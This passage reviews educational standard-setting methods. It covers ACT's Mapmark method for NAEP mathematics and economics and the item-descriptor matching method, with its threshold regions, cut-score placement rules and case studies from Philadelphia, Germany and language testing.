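The Angoff panelists had more trouble at Basic, where many of their item ratings did not fit their own overall cut scores. In Round 1, a typical rating implied a cut score 36 points away from the one the panelist ended up with. Some panelists gave borderline pupils a lower chance of answering correctly than guessing would give them. The errors largely cancelled out at Proficient and Advanced but not at Basic, where the group's cut score was about 9 points above the average that the separate ratings implied. Adjusting for this would raise the share of pupils at or above Basic by almost 10 percentage points.

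Correcting both methods in this way changes the Basic cut score to 245 for Mapmark and 240 for Angoff, which reverses their order. At Proficient the corrected figures are 268 and 286, so 18 of the 20 points remain unexplained. Wyse suggests that the two panels may have read the Proficient descriptor differently. He also mentions a problem Schulz had noted in the pilot, where panelists struggled with items that seemed out of order and may have placed their bookmarks too early as a result. The RP may also have contributed, since a value above 0.67 would have produced higher Mapmark cut scores and a smaller gap if panelists did not fully adjust to it.

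Wyse's index can't show which of these explanations is right, because it compares a cut score with what the panelist intended and doesn't measure whether that intention matched the level descriptor. His approach is also not entirely neutral. It extends a theory by his adviser, Mark Reckase, whose charts the Angoff panelists received as feedback, and Schulz had disputed how that theory applied to this pilot.

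### The operational meeting

According to Schulz and Mitzel, the median cut scores hardly changed in November 2004. Basic rose by one point in Round 2 and another in Round 3. Proficient rose by two points and then fell by one, and Advanced did not change.

Panelists' judgments of the domain scores in Round 2 are consistent with this. They marked 56 percent of the scores at the Basic boundary as OK, 54 percent at Proficient and 70 percent at Advanced. When they wanted a change at Basic or Proficient, they more often wanted a higher score than a lower one, and those were the two cut scores that rose. Schulz and Mitzel conclude that the panel was satisfied with what its first cut scores implied. Panelists in the field trials moved by as much as 13 points when using domain scores, which counts against the alternative explanation that people tend to stay near the group's median when they see it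 marked on a chart.

Schulz and Mitzel also report that the domains made sense to the panel. Panelists answered "yes" 93 percent of the time when asked whether each item was like the others in its domain. The rate was 96 percent for teachers, 91 percent for other educators and 89 percent for members of the general public, although one member of the public did so only 62 percent of the time.

This was a rather easy test, because panelists already knew which domain ACT had chosen and only had to see the resemblance. ACT's *Developing Achievement Levels on the 2006 National Assessment of Educational Progress* (2007) reports a harder one, in which people sorted items into the mathematics domains without knowing ACT's choices. A majority of the sorters agreed on a domain for 88 percent of the items, but the domain they most often chose matched ACT's for only 79 percent. So the domains were reasonably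 coherent, but about one item in five could have been placed in a different domain.

The impact data surprised and disappointed the panel, which had expected more pupils to reach each level, but the medians did not change between Rounds 3 and 4. In a questionnaire after the final round, 23 of the 31 panelists endorsed the cut score at each level. The rest were evenly divided between a higher and a lower cut score at Basic, but seven of the eight who wanted a different one at Advanced wanted it lower. NCES reported that in 2005, 61 percent of twelfth-graders were at or above Basic, 23 percent at or above Proficient and 2 percent at Advanced.

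### Economics without domain scores

ACT's next NAEP contract, for the 2006 grade 12 economics test, was a chance to see whether Mapmark's domains would work outside mathematics. The test was NAEP's first in economics. ACT began with the 20 content standards in the test's framework. Four economics experts rated how late in a course pupils typically master each topic, and the average ratings for the standards correlated at 0.63 to 0.66 with the items' actual difficulty. ACT ended up with 22 domains that differed somewhat in difficulty, with some overlap. Seven people, five of them economics teachers, then sorted the items into domains without knowing ACT's choices. A majority agreed on 94 percent of the items, and the panel's choices matched ACT's on 89 percent, both higher than in mathematics. The domains therefore worked in economics despite the doubt about less hierarchical subjects, although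 economics is probably an easier case than reading.

In December 2006, ACT ran a pilot with two versions of Mapmark. Both began with the same bookmark round and item maps. In later rounds, 17 panelists used domain scores as before. The other 16 looked at test booklets completed by pupils, four from the boundary of each level and four from the middle. They could see which questions a borderline pupil had answered well or badly, instead of a predicted percentage for each skill.

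ACT found that the domain and booklet versions produced very similar cut scores and percentages of pupils at each level. Panelists liked both but slightly preferred the booklets. The governing board's committee on standards chose the booklets for the operational meeting. Domains had been expensive to develop, while booklets were familiar to teachers and would work in any subject. ACT and the committee also thought that states could adopt the booklet version more easily because it was cheaper.

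This pilot comes closest to a controlled test of domain scores, and it weakens the case that they are Mapmark's most important feature. Panelists who never saw them set nearly the same cut scores as those who did. With panels this small, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference, and the pilot did not test what happens without any feedback on larger groups of items. But it suggests that a panel can do without domain scores if it has good examples of complete performances.

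The operational economics meeting took place in March 2007, again with 31 panelists in St Louis. It kept the long review of knowledge and skills, the ordered item booklet and the item maps, but had three rounds instead of four. The panel's cut scores put 79 percent of pupils at or above Basic, 42 percent at or above Proficient and 3 percent at Advanced. The same figures appear in The Nation's Report Card's *More than three-quarters of 12th-graders perform at or above the Basic achievement*, so the board seems to have accepted the recommendation.

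Later use of Mapmark is harder to trace. NCES's *The Setting of Achievement Levels* describes the 2005 mathematics method as a modified bookmark method with subscale feedback, but the methods for economics and the 2009 science test simply as bookmark methods. By its next new subject after mathematics, NAEP had replaced domain scores with pupils' booklets. For the 2011 writing test, it changed from a bookmark task to the body of work method, in which panelists judge complete samples of pupils' work and assign them to levels.

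### Satisfied panelists and accurate cut scores

Much of the published case for Mapmark rests on questionnaires. Schulz and Mitzel present them as evidence of procedural validity, meaning that panelists understood the process and could use it as intended. ACT regards an average above 3.5 out of 5 as acceptable, 4.0 as good and 4.5 as very good. The table gives the averages from four NAEP meetings, with the year of each test.

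| Question | Economics 2006 (Mapmark, booklets) | Mathematics 2005 (Mapmark, domains) | Civics 1998 (Angoff) | Mathematics 1992 (Angoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of the method | 4.42 | 4.28 | 3.59 | 4.07 |
| Confidence in own cut scores | 4.77 | 4.37 | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Opportunity to use best judgment | 4.81 | 4.57 | 4.11 | 4.46 |
| Clarity of instructions | 4.58 | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.13 |

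Mapmark with domains did at least as well as the Angoff meetings on nearly every question, although Schulz and Mitzel did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. Of the 29 panelists who completed the last questionnaire, 28 said they would definitely or probably sign a statement recommending the levels. These are good results for a complicated method, and they make it unlikely that panelists' confusion explains the cut scores, which would have been a serious objection.

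They are much weaker evidence that the cut scores were in the right place. The 1992 mathematics panel also rated its method effective and felt confident in its cut scores. Yet Bourque (2009), in *A History of NAEP Achievement Levels*, records that two outside evaluations in 1993, including the National Academy of Education's critique of the Angoff method, found that NAEP's levels did not meet technical expectations. The panel's satisfaction could not show whether the critics were right. Similarly, two conscientious panels in the pilot set Proficient cut scores 20 points apart, and both scores could not have been in the best place.

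If satisfaction did indicate accuracy, it would also count against the domain scores. The economics meeting, which did not use them, had the highest averages in the table. In the 2004 meeting, panelists found the ordered item booklet, which Mapmark inherited from the Bookmark method, the most helpful part of Mapmark. They gave it 4.76 for helpfulness, compared with 4.24 for the main item map and 4.21 for domain scores. Their confidence in judging whether domain scores should be higher or lower averaged 3.84.

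ACT's role is another reason for caution. It designed Mapmark, ran the trials and the operational meetings, wrote the questionnaires, and recommended the resulting cut scores to the board that was paying for the work. Schulz, who led much of the development, is also the first author of the main published account. Most of the people who judged Mapmark a success had helped build it, and outside researchers such as Wyse worked with data that ACT had collected. These ties do not make the findings wrong, and ACT openly reported some awkward ones, such as the cut scores' failure to converge when the RP changed.

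Better evidence would come from people who had not helped set the cut scores. ACT collected such evidence for economics, where a separate panel of teachers and other educators sorted pupils' booklets and test items into the levels, and judged the results consistent with the cut scores. The federal law of 2001 calls for a broader evaluation and keeps all NAEP levels on a trial basis until the responsible commissioner finds them reasonable, valid and informative to the public. According to NCES, they were still on a trial basis in January 2026.

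## How does item-descriptor matching turn matches into a cut score?

In item-descriptor matching, the cut score normally goes in the stretch of the ordered item booklet where panelists' matches change from one level to the next. Finding that stretch replaces the two-in-three judgment used in Mapmark's first round.

Ferrara and colleagues trace item-descriptor matching to 1991, when Maryland's education department and the publisher CTB McGraw-Hill worked out how to report results from the state's new school tests. The department and the research company Westat used an early version in 1993 to set additional cut scores for the 1992 tests. The American Institutes for Research (AIR) refined the method in 2000 for end-of-course examinations in Philadelphia. Ferrara, Perie and Johnson presented it at a conference in 2002 and described it fully in their 2008 paper. In 2012 Ferrara published another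 account with Daniel Lewis, one of the developers of the Bookmark method. The testing organisation Cognia cites that account as its source for the method in its *2022 MSAA Standard-Setting Report*, which covers science tests for pupils with significant cognitive disabilities in several US states and territories.

### The matching question

Panelists work with the booklet, an item map and a descriptor for every level, including the one below the lowest cut score. Like Mapmark panelists, they first ask what each item requires and what makes it harder than the items before it. Ferrara and colleagues recommend that panelists discuss these two questions together. Each panelist then decides alone which level descriptor most closely matches the knowledge and skills the item requires.

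Training slides from the next meeting, reproduced in Cognia (2023), give an example of a match. Three of the grade 8 science descriptors cover how living things grow. At Level 2, pupils identify factors that could affect growth by asking questions. At Level 3, they analyse data to determine whether a particular factor affects growth, and at Level 4 they use data to explain how various factors influence it. One practice item has a table showing plant growth with fertiliser. It matches Level 3 because pupils must analyse data, which the Level 2 descriptor does not mention, but don't have to explain the influence of several factors. According to the slides, "has a data table" is not an adequate reason for the match, since it describes the item's appearance, not what the pupil must do.

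The separate pages for an item worth several points can match different levels. In Ferrara and colleagues' example of the method, the first point of one written question matches Basic, the second Proficient and the third Advanced. Panelists judge each page with the scoring guide and sample answers in front of them.

Some items will not clearly fit either of two neighbouring levels. In the 2008 version, panelists may then record "threshold region" instead of a level. In its 2023 training slides, Cognia told panelists to choose the closer level and write a note for the later discussion. Every item then has a level, which is convenient for statistical analysis, but only the notes show which matches were confident and which were reluctant.

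### Finding the threshold region

If item difficulty followed the descriptors perfectly, the matches would change once at each boundary and the cut score would be obvious. In practice, the matches usually switch back and forth over a stretch of items, which Ferrara and colleagues call the threshold region. This may happen, they say, because panelists are unsure, the descriptors are vague, or something incidental made an item harder than its content suggests.

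The region opens at the first match to the higher level after a consistent run of matches to the lower one. It closes on the page before the first run of three matches to the higher level. Ferrara and colleagues compare the rule to those used in individual IQ tests to decide when to stop. Their invented example has 46 pages and four levels:

| Pages | Scale locations | Matches in page order |
|---|---|---|
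| 1–8 | 462–490 | All Below Basic |
| 9–14 | 492–499 | Basic, Below Basic, Basic, Basic, Below Basic, Below Basic |
| 15–19 | 500–502 | All Basic |
| 20–21 | 504–505 | Proficient, Basic |
| 22–32 | 507–514 | All Proficient |
| 33–38 | 515–517 | Advanced, Proficient, Proficient, Advanced, Advanced, Proficient |
| 39–46 | 517–520 | All Advanced |

The lowest threshold region starts on page 9, the first page matched to Basic. It ends on page 14, because the first run of three Basic matches starts on page 15. Pages 11 and 12 are also Basic, but page 13 is Below Basic and breaks the run. The region covers locations from 492 to 499. Under the same rule, the region between Basic and Proficient is only two pages long, and the region between Proficient and Advanced is six.

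The matches in the region show which items caused doubt, so the panel can discuss them, and a facilitator can see that one Basic item among several Proficient ones is probably an oddity. A Bookmark panelist also meets items that seem out of order but records only a page number. Ferrara and colleagues also point out that item writers can learn from the matches.

A run of three is not strong evidence that the level has changed, though. A panelist who could not tell two levels apart and chose between them by coin toss would match three items in a row to the higher level after 14 items on average. The rule also needs at least three neighbouring items that clearly fit each higher level, and a short booklet may not have them for every level.

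The Council of Europe's *Relating Language Examinations to the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages* (2009) describes the method for language tests reported on the framework's six levels, from A1 to C2. In this version, the threshold region must have at least three consecutive matches to the lower level before it as well as three to the higher level after it. The manual also warns that if many of the hardest items at one level are harder than the easiest items at the next, the threshold regions become very wide and the method loses its intuitive appeal. This can happen even when every panelist matches carefully, because an item can require only simple knowledge and still be difficult.

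### Choosing a point in the region

Someone still has to choose a single scale value within the region. Ferrara and colleagues prefer to leave this choice to the panelists. Each panelist rereads the items in the region and looks for the first item whose demands are closer to the higher descriptor than to the lower one.

If panelists take this instruction literally, they will always choose the first page of the region unless they change their match for that item, because the region starts at the first item they matched to the higher level. In the example, the cut scores would then be 492, 504 and 515. The instruction makes more sense if panelists look for the point where the demands of the items change as a group. Ferrara and colleagues seem to intend this, since they say that panelists consider blocks of items instead of individual ones in later rounds.

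Another option is to use the first item above the region. Cognia's 2022 panelists did something similar, placing each cut score at the item where they judged the higher level's region to begin. Analysts can also calculate the cut score, most simply as the midpoint between the locations of the region's first and last items. For Basic this gives (492 + 499)/2 = 495.5, for Proficient (504 + 505)/2 = 504.5, and for Advanced (515 + 517)/2 = 516.

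The midpoint depends only on the two items at the ends of the region. If the panelist had matched page 9 to Below Basic, the region would start at page 11 and the midpoint would rise from 495.5 to 498. The matches on pages 10 to 13 could change in many ways without moving the midpoint.

Logistic regression uses more of the matches. It fits an S-shaped curve to the chance that an item receives a match to the higher level or above, given its location on the scale. The cut score is the location where that chance is one half, so that a match on either side of the boundary is equally likely. If p is the chance and x the location, the model is

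ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x

When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the cut score is −β₀/β₁.

The Council of Europe works through the calculation for the body of work method. The same arithmetic applies to matches if item locations replace the scores on the work. Fifteen panelists judged seven samples of work near the boundary between levels A2 and B1:

| Score on the work | Panelists who judged it B1 or higher | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
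|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 of 15 | −0.69 |
| 33 | 4 of 15 | −1.01 |
| 34 | 6 of 15 | −0.41 |
| 35 | 8 of 15 | 0.13 |
| 36 | 7 of 15 | −0.13 |
| 37 | 9 of 15 | 0.41 |
| 38 | 11 of 15 | 1.01 |

A straight line through the last column has an intercept of −10.3744 and a slope of 0.29358. The cut score is 10.3744/0.29358 = 35.34, which the panel would round to 35 or 36. The panel's judgments do not rise steadily with the score, since fewer panelists put the work scoring 33 at B1 than the work scoring 32. The regression smooths out such reversals, which complicate the run-of-three rule.

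This simplified calculation can be done in a spreadsheet, but it fails when the panelists are unanimous, because the logarithm is then infinite. It also can't handle a single panelist's matches, where p is always 0 or 1. Full logistic regression avoids both problems by finding the curve that makes the whole pattern of matches most likely. The third row below gives its values for all 46 pages of Ferrara and colleagues' example.

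| Rule | Basic | Proficient | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| First page of the region | 492 | 504 | 515 |
| Midpoint of the region | 495.5 | 504.5 | 516 |
| Logistic regression | 495.3 | 504.4 | 515.4 |
| First page above the region | 500 | 507 | 517 |

The midpoint and the regression give nearly the same cut scores, but using the first page above the region raises the standard at every level because it places the cut above all the doubtful items. The choice of rule matters most at Basic, where the highest and lowest cut scores are eight points apart, compared with three at Proficient and two at Advanced. At each level, the difference is the width of the region plus the gap to the next item.

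Ferrara and colleagues allow the regression to include or exclude the items that clearly match a level, but their example shows why excluding them is risky. Within pages 9 to 14, the three Basic items have an average location of 495.3 and the three Below Basic items have an average of 498. A curve fitted to these six pages alone would slope the wrong way, with harder items less likely to match the higher level.

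In 2023 Cognia calculated the two upper cut scores by logistic regression, using the matches of all the panelists. The panelists never placed a cut score themselves. Regression also gives a standard error, but this error will be too small if the calculation treats several panelists' matches of the same item as independent. Letting analysts calculate the cut score saves time and makes the result reproducible, but panelists lose the direct control that Ferrara and colleagues valued.

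Cognia could not use regression to set the lowest cut score because there were no matches below the boundary. The test had no items written for Level 1, and the Level 1 descriptor essentially described pupils who performed inconsistently at Level 2. Cognia instead used the ability at which pupils would answer half of the Level 2 items correctly after allowing for guessing. The Council of Europe similarly doubts that the method can work for a pass or fail decision, because it is hard to describe what someone who deserves to fail can do. The first Philadelphia panels did set a single pass mark, by matching items to one description of a passing performance with the answers "yes", "no" or "maybe". This avoids describing failure, but the items below the mark have in common only that they fit the description poorly.

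### Recording and revising the matches

Panelists enter their matches on the item map or a separate form. On the form that Ferrara and colleagues recommend, they record the first and last page of each level and each threshold region, and the page of each cut score. The page ranges must be in order and cannot overlap. If Basic ends on page 19, for example, the next region cannot begin before page 20, and the Proficient cut score must be in that region or on the first page after it. This layout reminds panelists of the method's logic and makes contradictory entries easy to spot. Analysts then calculate the median cut score and prepare feedback for the next round.

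The recommended workshop takes about three days and has three rounds:

1. Panelists discuss what the items require, match them to descriptors independently and place their cut scores.
2. They learn where they agreed and disagreed with others about matches and regions, review their matches, and adjust their cut scores.
3. They see how far the panel's cut scores differ and what percentage of test-takers would reach each level, and then make a final choice alone.

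A panel short of time can combine the last two rounds. Panelists then receive all the feedback at once, so they see the percentages before they have settled their disagreements about content.

Ferrara and colleagues argue that the method suits new tests because small changes in the items' estimated difficulty can have little effect on the cut score. Estimates from a field trial may shift when pupils take the test seriously. If the cut score is the midpoint of a region, a shift in an item inside the region usually has no effect, and a shift in an item at either end moves the cut score only half as far. This argument is reasonable for the midpoint, but it does not apply to the rule they recommend, in which panelists choose one item in the region. The cut score is then that item's location and moves with it, as in a Bookmark exercise. In 2008 Ferrara and colleagues still planned to test their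 claim by setting standards on field-trial data and checking them a year later.

### Does the method avoid probability judgments?

The matching question doesn't refer to probability, and panelists don't need to know which response probability (RP) determined the order of the booklet. Ferrara and colleagues say the RP matters only when analysts place the items on the scale.

The response probability (RP) links the panelists' classification of items to a cut score that classifies people. If the items have been located at an RP of 0.67, a cut score of 495.5 means that a pupil just reaching Basic has a two-in-three chance of answering an item at that location correctly. At an RP of 0.50, the same pupil would have an even chance. The panelists never say which probability they had in mind.

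The Council of Europe shows the consequence with a hypothetical case in which two well-trained panels match the same items. One panel's item locations are based on an RP of 0.50 and the other's on two thirds. The test uses the Rasch model, in which all items discriminate equally, so both booklets have the same order. There is no reason to expect the panels' threshold regions to differ, yet their cut scores will be about 0.69 apart on the ability scale. The manual concludes that the standards are "arbitrary to a large degree".

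In the manual's sample matching form, the region runs from −1.63 to −1.20, with a midpoint of about −1.42. That midpoint corresponds to about 9 correct answers in the manual's sample conversion table. Adding 0.69 raises the requirement to about 14, even though the items, descriptors and matches are the same.

Baldwin and colleagues' experiment suggests that Bookmark panelists may not adjust fully to the response probability (RP). Panelists who match items to descriptors have no reason to adjust to it at all. This makes their task easier, but it leaves the choice of RP entirely to the analysts, even though that choice affects the standard. Ferrara and colleagues recognise this as a policy choice and want policymakers and other stakeholders to take part in it.

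Cognia's 2023 procedure used two RP values. It ordered the booklet at an RP of 0.50 but, according to the technical appendix, used locations at 0.67 in the regression. For an item with a discrimination of 1, the location at 0.67 is about 0.7 higher on the ability scale than the location at 0.50. In grade 5, the final cut scores for Levels 3 and 4 were less than 0.6 apart. Using 0.50 in the regression could therefore have moved a cut score by more than the width of a level, even if the panelists' matches stayed the same.

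One way to avoid the RP is to count items instead of using their locations. The Council of Europe's manual describes a related procedure, the basket method. Panelists receive no information about difficulty and put each item in a "basket" for the level at which a person should already be able to answer it. If a panelist puts 2 items in A1, 7 in A2 and 12 in B1, a person needs 21 correct answers to reach B1. This requires no statistical model, but the cut score doesn't account for the harder items that a person at B1 would sometimes get right. The manual reports that the method tends to set lower standards than others, based on comparisons that were unpublished at the time.

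### The borderline test-taker returns

Ferrara and colleagues say that panelists do not have to imagine someone who is barely in a level. That is true of the matching question, but less clearly true of placing the cut score, because the instructions for that step ask panelists where the items begin to match what is required "just to pass" the examination. They also recommend that panels discuss the difference between someone at the top of one level and someone at the bottom of the next.

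Later versions rely on the borderline test-taker even more openly. Cognia's 2022 report repeats that panelists need not keep such a pupil in mind, then explains that they match items to borderline descriptors, written to describe pupils at the boundary. The 2023 slides tell panelists to consider whether a pupil just beginning to show a level's skills would succeed on an item "more often than not", which is a probability judgment about a borderline pupil with a criterion of one half.

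AIR adapted the method for science tests in Rhode Island and Vermont because one long task on these tests can provide evidence of several skills. Panelists match "scoring assertions", statements of what a pupil's response shows, to the descriptors. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *Multi-State Science Assessment 2020–2021 Technical Report* records that facilitators nevertheless asked panelists to think about pupils who "Just Barely" qualify for each level, and that a practice quiz checked whether panelists could say where these pupils fall on the scale.

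It is hard to turn matches into a cut score without considering the borderline test-taker, because a descriptor covers a whole level. Even if an item fits the Proficient descriptor perfectly, the match doesn't show whether someone who has just reached Proficient should answer it correctly nearly always or only half the time. Written borderline descriptors give panelists a shared description of that person, which is probably better than having each panelist imagine one. But panelists still have to decide what is just enough to reach the level, and the response probability (RP) still determines how reliably someone at the cut score must answer correctly.

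## How well has item-descriptor matching worked in practice?

Most of the evidence on item-descriptor matching comes from panels that used it to set real cut scores, with no second panel for comparison. Their results show how closely panelists agreed and whether they were comfortable with the task, but are much less informative about whether the cut scores were right.

### A pass mark for high school science

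Ferrara and colleagues describe the first operational use in most detail. In April 2000 Philadelphia's school district needed a pass mark for a high school science examination, Living Environment I. Six teachers took part, although the published results cover only five panelists. They practised on old NAEP history questions, then worked through a booklet that ordered the items by the percentage of pupils who had answered them correctly in a field trial. Each panelist marked a threshold region and later placed a cut score.

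| Panelist | Threshold region (items) | Region on the score scale | Cut score, Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–42 | 189–203 | 200 |
| 2 | 21–30 | 189–194 | 191 |
| 3 | 13–28 | 186–193 | 193 |
| 4 | 24–32 | 191–196 | 190 |
| 5 | 17–47 | 187–207 | 200 |

Together the regions ran from item 13 to item 47, and only items 24 to 28 were in all five. The panelists agreed that the combined region was too wide and, after discussing the items at both ends, narrowed it to items 20 to 41, or 189 to 201 on the scale. Each then looked for the point in that region where the items began to fit the description of a passing performance. The resulting cut scores ran from 190 to 200, almost the full width of the region. The panelists discussed the differences, but none of them would change their cut score.

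The panelists reached agreement only in Round 3. Facilitators first showed them that 64 percent of pupils in the field trial would pass at the median cut score of 193, 55 percent at the highest (200), and 67 percent at the lowest (190, though the pass-rate table gives it as 191). The facilitators then said that they wanted some convergence and suggested that the panelists look instead for the first item, in order of difficulty, that pupils must answer correctly to show that they knew enough science to pass. The panel settled on a point between items 29 and 30, so a pupil scoring 193 would fail and one scoring 194 would pass.

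The matching therefore contributed rather little to the final agreement. Panelists saw the pass rates, heard the request for convergence and received a new question in the same round, so nobody can say which of these moved the two panelists at 200. The new question is closer to the Bookmark method than to matching, because it asks what a pupil must get right.

The pass mark itself depends more on the matching, since the mark is almost the same as the Round 2 median. If the facilitators had adopted that median, about the same share of pupils would have passed. Like any cut score from an ordered item booklet, the pass mark also depends on the response probability, which was 0.50 here.

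### Three examinations in 2007

In summer 2007, panels in three workshops used the method to set Basic and Proficient cut scores for high school examinations. Each workshop had two rounds. The table shows the median cut score as a page of the ordered item booklet, with the lowest and highest pages in brackets.

| Examination and level | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, Basic | 18.5 (11–28) | 18 (18–20) |
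| Biology, Proficient | 44.5 (31–48) | 41 (33–45) |
| Environmental and earth science, Basic | 14.5 (9–28) | 17.5 (16–28) |
| Environmental and earth science, Proficient | 44 (28–50) | 43.5 (37–48) |
| English, Basic | 18 (11–20) | 17 (11–19) |
| English, Proficient | 33 (23–37) | 32.5 (27–34) |

For English Proficient in Round 2, Ferrara and colleagues report a range of 13 pages, but their highest and lowest pages are only 7 apart, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Either way, the range was narrower than the 14 pages of Round 1.

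All six ranges narrowed. The range for Basic fell from 17 pages to 2 in biology but only from 9 to 8 in English. The medians moved by 3.5 pages at most. Ferrara and colleagues take the convergence as evidence that the method and the workshop procedures worked.

The shrinking ranges are weak evidence because panelists receive feedback about one another's judgments before Round 2. Some of those far from the group will move towards it under almost any method, which is why Schulz and Mitzel hid the distribution of cut scores from Mapmark panelists. That kind of pressure would shrink the ranges around a nearly fixed median, but the same pattern would appear if outlying panelists had misread some items and corrected themselves. We can't distinguish between the two explanations from these figures, and page numbers don't show how far apart the cut scores were on the scale.

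Ferrara and colleagues also report that some panelists struggled to see why their matches should form runs separated by a mixed stretch, even after facilitators had repeated the matching question many times. The Philadelphia panelists needed extra time to understand how one written question could match different descriptions depending on how many points a student earned.

By 2008, people other than its developers had used item-descriptor matching. Sireci and colleagues applied it in 2007 to an adaptive mathematics test for adults, using logistic regression, and testing staff without graduate training in measurement ran it in Bahia, Brazil. Ferrara and colleagues cite both cases as signs that the method is robust. The cases at least suggest that it doesn't depend on a few experts.

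### An adult science test in Germany

*Setting standards to a scientific literacy test for adults*, a chapter by Haschke, Kampa and colleagues in Blömeke and Gustafsson's *Standard Setting in Education* (2017), evaluated item-descriptor matching more fully. The test had 22 items, and 6,625 German adults aged 27 to 69 had taken it. Haschke and colleagues chose the method because it didn't require experts to imagine an adult who was only just literate in science, which they had little basis for doing because the test was the first of its kind.

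Their panel of seven met in February 2015. It had two specialists each in biology, chemistry and physics, and a psychologist. Most had worked on tests for pupils, and two doubted beforehand that they could judge adults' skills well enough. The descriptors covered two levels, Basic and Advanced, because 22 items were too few for more. In the first two rounds, each panelist's cut score was the midpoint of their threshold region.

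| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Items that all seven matched to the same level | 8 | 11 |
| Agreement (kappa) | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Individual cut scores | Items 4 to 15 | Items 5 to 16 |
| Mean cut score | Item 8.43 | Item 10.5 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If a panel used two levels equally often, for example, two panelists would agree on half the items by chance. A kappa of 0.38 would then mean they agreed on 69 percent of the items, and 0.63 would mean about 82 percent.

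Agreement on the matches rose considerably, but the individual cut scores still spanned 11 items, half the test. In Round 3 the panel discussed the disputed items and set the boundary at item 16. This matched the highest individual cut score in Round 2 and was more than five items above the mean.

This gap arose mainly because three panelists had matched the first two items, the easiest in the booklet, to Advanced. These items seemed to require advanced abilities even though adults had found them easy. An Advanced match at the start of the booklet extends the threshold region down to the first page, which lowers the midpoint. Suppose a panelist's matches are mixed from item 12 to item 15 and clearly Advanced from item 16. The midpoint is 13.5. If the same panelist also matches item 1 to Advanced, the region runs from 1 to 15 and the midpoint drops to 8.

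Haschke and colleagues calculate that the cut score would have fallen after item 13 in both rounds under a different rule, which places it at the first run of three Advanced matches. They suggest using that rule or removing the misplaced items. Removal makes sense if the questions are badly written. But when an item looks hard and proves easy, the experts may also be wrong about what adults find hard, and removing the item would hide their mistake.

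The discussion probably corrected a flaw in the midpoint rule. But it also made the final cut score depend more on a group decision than on the matches, and the study doesn't show whether a second panel would also have settled on item 16 after discussion.

The panel had to use another method to set the boundary below Basic. Panelists decided together how many of the 22 items a minimally literate adult could answer. This required them to imagine such a person, which item-descriptor matching had been chosen to avoid. Cognia also needed a separate procedure for its lowest cut score.

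Panelists were satisfied with the process. In the last questionnaire, their average ratings for four aspects of it were between 3.39 and 3.95 out of 4, and all seven agreed that the cut scores were reliable.

Haschke and colleagues compare their kappa with those from two 2013 studies that also used item-descriptor matching. Freunberger's 23 experts reached between 0.24 and 0.43 over three rounds, and Bazinger and colleagues' 14 panelists reached 0.46 after a third round. The German panel had a higher kappa, but it had only two descriptors to choose from, and Haschke and colleagues acknowledge that this made the task much easier.

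An ordered item booklet also makes some agreement likely, however well panelists understand the content. Two panelists who just match early pages to the lower level and late pages to the higher one will often agree. A moderate kappa is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the items were in random order.

### Different cut scores from the same judgments

The German study shows how much the placement rule can matter. In *Methods for Setting Cut Scores in Criterion-referenced Achievement Tests*, Kaftandjieva (2010) studied this problem directly by applying six rules for calculating cut scores to the same judgments. Her judges decided the lowest language level at which a person could answer each item correctly. She did not test item-descriptor matching itself, but she names it as a method with similar output, a list of items with a level beside each.

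In her worked example, one judge classified the 27 items of an English reading test. The boundary between levels A2 and B1 differed by up to 6 raw points depending on the rule. That is three times the test's standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a person's score.

The judge's levels in this example also did not follow the items' real difficulty. The 12 items placed at B1 had an average difficulty of 0.33, the four at B2 averaged 0.50 and the two at C1 averaged 0.62. One of the six rules in effect sets each boundary at the average difficulty of the items in the higher level. It gave boundaries at 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, so three more correct answers would move someone from A2 to C1. In item-descriptor matching, the same judgments would tend to produce long threshold regions and few clear runs.

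Kaftandjieva applied the rules to three more tests, of Finnish listening, English reading and Swedish grammar, with panels of 7, 10 and 13 judges. The panel of seven agreed most closely. The 13 judges of the Swedish test disagreed so much that she calls their judgments inconsistent. These results suggest that a larger panel cannot make up for judges who understand the levels differently, although it does give a more precise average when other things are equal.

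### Recent language tests

Item-descriptor matching has become more common in language testing, where the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR) supplies ready-made descriptors. Kollias (2025), in *Avant STAMP CEFR English Proficiency Test*, reports two online workshops held in 2024, one for the reading section of an adaptive test and one for the listening section. Each had 14 judges, who matched 86 items over two rounds and about 19.5 hours of meetings. Judges had to name the descriptors behind each match, so they had a record of their reasons for the discussion.

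The workshops used a normal ordered item booklet, except that Kollias kept items belonging to the same text together and ordered the texts by the average difficulty of their items. Judges also saw a difficulty value for each item. This helps them notice an item that is harder than it looks, but they can also rely on it when the descriptors don't make the item's level clear.

The judges agreed or strongly agreed with 95 percent of the survey statements about the reading workshop and almost 96 percent of those about listening. Their few complaints were mainly about the online tools and the pace of the orientation session. Kollias also reports classification accuracy above 95 percent at every level and concludes that the cut scores are valid and reliable.

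Classification accuracy estimates how often measurement error would put a test-taker on the wrong side of a given cut score. It does not measure whether the cut score is in the right place, so a precise test can classify people very consistently around a boundary that is much too high or too low. Kollias acknowledges that no external evidence was available, because the workshops took place before the test was public.

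Kanistra (2025), in *Linking ISE Digital to the CEFR*, used item-descriptor matching for the speaking and writing parts of an English test from Trinity College London, the exam board where she works. Each part had 15 panelists. The reading and listening parts use multiple-choice questions, so they look more like the tests for which the method was developed, but for these she chose an approach of her own. It groups items into clusters statistically and then locates cut scores in the threshold regions between the clusters.

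She found high agreement among the judges, and estimates of classification consistency met or exceeded the usual benchmarks for high-stakes tests. Most of this evidence again concerns consistency within the study. She also compared cut scores with results from DIALANG, an older diagnostic language test, but only for listening and reading, the two skills for which she did not use matching.

The most extensive study of the method is probably Kanistra's *Evaluating the Item Descriptor (ID) Matching Method* (2026), a 432-page book that grew out of her doctoral research. It compares in-person and online workshops and analyses panelists' discussions. According to the University of Bremen's *Exploring the feasibility of using the Item Descriptor (ID) method*, the doctoral project set out to find a cut score on a test written for a single level, B2, which is demanding because the method normally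 relies on runs of items that clearly belong to different levels. Kanistra also planned to interview panelists afterwards about what they were thinking as they made their judgments.

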